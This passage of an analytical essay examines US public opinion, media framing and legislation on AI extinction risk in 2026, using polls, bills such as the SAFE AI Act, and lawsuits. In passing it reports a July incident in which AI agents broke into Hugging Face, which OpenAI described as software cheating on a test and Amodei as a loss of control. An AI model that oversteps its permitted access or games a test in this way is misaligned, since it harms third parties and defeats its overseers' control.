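Amodei was not asking anyone to stop training models. He thought the six-month pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, just as experiments on bacteria would teach them little about human psychology. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers had also petitioned the American government. The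 warning was now much clearer about what should be done than the one-sentence statement on extinction that Amodei and Altman signed in 2023, which had asked for nothing in particular.

When a journalist asked Trump about extinction on 11 September, he said his only concern was failing to win at AI (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Three days later he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Trump telling the audience that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Huang was milder. He praised Coxon's courage and said companies should pause if they felt out of control, but called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science".

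People argued about what sort of accident the break-in was, as Hilgartner and Bosk would have expected. OpenAI described it as software cheating on a test, while Amodei described it as an early loss of control. Some researchers objected to the word "rogue", because the agents were pursuing a goal that people had set. In November, California's government told a court that a company had been careless.

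### Do companies gain from advertising danger?

When Amodei wrote in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI systems, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. Both accusations returned in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that says its product could take over the internet is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful.

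The week before Trump's call, Huang had said at a Goldman Sachs conference, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem." He was talking about fear of cyberattacks, which helps sell security products, but the same argument could apply to warnings about extinction. Scribner points out that Nvidia itself has an enormous stake in AI's continued success.

Coxon does not fit the marketing theory well. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a rise in Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan is also hard to explain as advertising.

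Opponents also used the companies' warnings against them in court. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. They cited company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. Investors were evidently not scared away, since Anthropic went ahead later that month with what Kendall-Taylor (2026), in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, calls a "turbulent $2 trillion public offering".

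A better criticism accepts that Amodei is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Dave Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which he thought was winning the race, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf's most practical objection is that outside evaluators whom a company invites in, and who earn a fraction of what its staff do, will sooner or later apply for jobs there. Banks, by contrast, tolerate government supervisors in their offices because the law makes them. Karpf compares the evaluators' relationship with the company to that of Arthur Andersen, the accountants who approved the energy company Enron's misleading books, with Enron.

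Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked for binding rules in June and again in September. But Karpf is right that voluntary access is weak, because Anthropic could withdraw it as soon as an evaluator found something embarrassing.

Ball argues that the industry has trained the public to treat the people who build AI as the authorities on it, and cites the linguist Emily Bender's objection to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. This is a reasonable criticism of the September coverage, much of which presented Coxon's job as proof of his forecast. It is less convincing as an account of where the idea came from, because Bostrom published *Superintelligence* before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and some of the best-known people who share his worry are academics.

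In a Politico poll that September, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Yet Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in those leaders. The two findings are compatible, because people often believe speakers they distrust when those speakers seem to be arguing against their own interests.

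### How much of the belief was new?

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the details of the Politico poll. Public First, a London firm separate from the super PAC network of the same name, asked 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Of these, 17 per cent said this was almost certain, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate, a total of 63 per cent.

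Quinnipiac's national poll of adults, published on 30 September, found a higher figure. In it, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned). Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still be "somewhat concerned" that it is possible, so the difference between the two polls does not mean that fear rose by 10 points in two weeks.

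Wording affects answers on policy in the same way. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered more choices, and 47 per cent chose slowing down, while only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

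In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 people the same question that November, the figure was 43 per cent. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36 per cent for the same wording among 1,110 people at the end of 2024. Concern therefore fell while fewer politicians were talking about extinction, as Downs would have predicted.

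By September 2026, liberals were more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

Some of the increase came before Coxon's resignation. In October 2025, a Yahoo News survey by YouGov, cited by SmarterArticles, found that 53 per cent of 1,770 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Opinion of AI in general was also worsening before September. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent, close to its 2023 level. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that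 about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern was growing among young adults, who were worried about jobs.

The alarm seems to have changed people's views of AI's effect on everyday life very little. When Quinnipiac asked in September whether AI would do more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives, 53 per cent said more harm and 34 per cent said more good, almost the same as in March. Polls also show no clear rise in the share who thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in May, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64 per cent from an AP-NORC poll in October. The two pollsters use different methods, so the lower figure isn't good evidence of a fall.

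### Party and salience after the remark

In October 2025 Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* had found the same that June, although the parties disagreed about whether to trust the government to regulate AI. Before the break-in, YouGov asked in March 2026 whether people worried that "a technology" would end the human race, and in May it asked about the pace of AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, the week after Trump's call.

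| Poll | Answer | Democrats or equivalent | Republicans or equivalent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| YouGov, May 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
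| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

It is unclear whether the gap more than doubled after the "hoax" remark, as the polls suggest. Only the two polls of liberals and conservatives used the same question, and they are three years apart. A question about "very serious" risks also picks out people with strong views, who tend to be more partisan. Democrats were already more worried than Republicans in March.

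Independents' poll answers hint that Trump's words had some effect. In May they were almost level with Republicans on the pace of AI, at 69 per cent. In late September 45 per cent of them called the risks very serious, which put them much closer to Democrats. This is consistent with Republicans taking a cue from their president while everyone else responded to the news. But the rise among liberals has another possible explanation. People who dislike Trump may have become more worried because he dismissed the danger, or may have followed Senator Bernie Sanders, who was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence. These explanations cannot be told apart without a poll that asked the same people the same question before and after 14 September.

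The remark did not bring most of Trump's voters round to his view. The Politico interviews took place around the day he made it, and 60 per cent of his voters still saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, while 44 per cent wanted a pause. The parties had not split completely within a fortnight, but that is not very reassuring for people who want AI safety to stay bipartisan, because climate change took much longer to divide the parties.

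There is less evidence about salience. SmarterArticles argues that the belief in extinction has hardly affected what people do, and points out that AI was missing from the sixteen national worries in a Gallup survey in March. But Gallup wrote the list, so the omission reflects its choice of questions more than what Americans would have mentioned unprompted. The huge audience for Coxon's posts is evidence of attention, which can disappear in a week. Pollsters told The Argument that opinion could move quickly once a theoretical danger became real. One worried that only a crisis would make voters care enough, and the break-in, though real, was not a crisis for most people.

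One poll suggests that voters are worried about AI and also want political action. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos finding from October that most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough. These voters may still choose candidates based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

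### From alarm to bills and lawsuits

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to *Transformer*'s article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further on 23 September with a bill that would ban superintelligence and set penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work.

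The framings in the table are inferences from what each text would do.

| Text or action in 2026 | Closest framing | What it requires or would require |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Existential risk | No superintelligence, and a pause in developing the most advanced models |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Existential risk, treated as a matter for inspectors | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
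| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The same | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Existential risk and present harms | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Present harms | Documents and testimony about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy |
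| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Present harms | OpenAI must answer a claim that poor safeguards made the July attack foreseeable |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | A mild version of existential risk | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| UN secretary-general's appeal | Risk in general | A global framework within a year, with independent oversight |

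The MONITOR Act would introduce the kind of licensing that Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023 and later called disastrous. The SAFE AI Act is the bill closest to Amodei's plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation in November, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Anyone who suspects companies of writing their own rules will notice the bill's overlap with Amodei's plan, but the draft would have the government choose the evaluators, which largely meets Karpf's objection.

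In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was much stronger than in 2023, when nobody had a workable licensing system to offer. The politics stream was weaker, because the president denied that there was a problem and the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer. Most of the act's measures would also take 18 months to start, while Amodei was warning about the next 6 to 12 months.

Institutions that already had legal powers moved faster. CBS News's October report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the Federal Trade Commission was looking for violations of consumer protection law. The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. According to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs models. Although the president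 had called the danger a hoax, the commission could investigate without taking a position on extinction, because it only has to ask whether a company treated people unfairly or misled them.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A judge can decide that without forecasting what more powerful models will do. The suit resembles the cases over chatbots and teenagers, in which the families could name a product, a company and an injury. But this incident also involved the behaviour that people worried about extinction fear most, so a ruling against OpenAI could make companies more careful with dangerous models as well as with consumer products.

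The two international texts were less demanding, and neither obliges companies to do anything. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, but it marks President Macron's return to safety, less than two years after he used a summit in Paris to promote investment. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made this appeal on 23 November.

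Kendall-Taylor runs the FrameWorks Institute, an American group that studies how people understand public issues. He thinks supporters of regulation were undermining themselves. One senator compared the Senate to a glacier beside a rushing stream of AI risks. Kendall-Taylor argues that such language, like stories of apocalypse and utopia, makes AI sound unstoppable, so people see no point in trying to control it. He would rather remind them that companies make these products and governments can regulate companies. He also dislikes talk of rogue agents with motives, because it encourages lawmakers to think about punishing the agents instead of supervising whoever built them.

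His advice on agency is consistent with the experiment in which a hopeful article about existential risk raised support for regulation more than a frightening one did. But there was little sign of resignation in the autumn polls. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of respondents wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. People may still give up later if they keep hearing warnings and see Congress do nothing.

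### Did events do what messages could not?

In the 2025 message ranking, existential risk came last among six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message was the most compelling reason to act, while Quinnipiac's figure of 73 per cent comes from asking whether people were concerned at all. Widespread belief in the risk already coexisted with a low ranking in October 2025, when extinction came last and the Yahoo News survey found that a majority thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Quinnipiac's higher figure a year later is therefore weak evidence that the message has become a strong one.

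In the autumn polls that offered a choice, more people worried about human misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. The poll came two months after agents had broken into a real company, and a few weeks after the most widely read warning about AI ever to come from inside the industry. The result fits the earlier test, in which messages about weapons did better than messages about extinction. Still, a third of the public is a large share for a danger that had once seemed to belong in films. No one had asked a comparable question before the break-in, so the trend is unknown.

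Events made the existential-risk framing more credible in a way that messages could not. Before July, campaigners had only laboratory tests and arguments. Afterwards they could cite a real incident that the company responsible did not deny, although it was much smaller than Hiroshima and people could reasonably disagree about what it implied. The messengers also changed, and a warning is more persuasive from someone who gives up shares to make it than from a campaigner. The incident, the resignation and Amodei's essay all came within ten weeks, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

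The ranking may have changed, and a cheap survey could test this. Researchers could show the same 18 messages to a new sample, add one about Hugging Face, and include a control group to measure whether each message makes people more willing to act. Until then, the safest reading is that the summer's events made extinction more believable, particularly to liberals, and led lawmakers to include it in bills. Officials with enforcement powers mostly used them that autumn against company misconduct that they could already punish under existing law.
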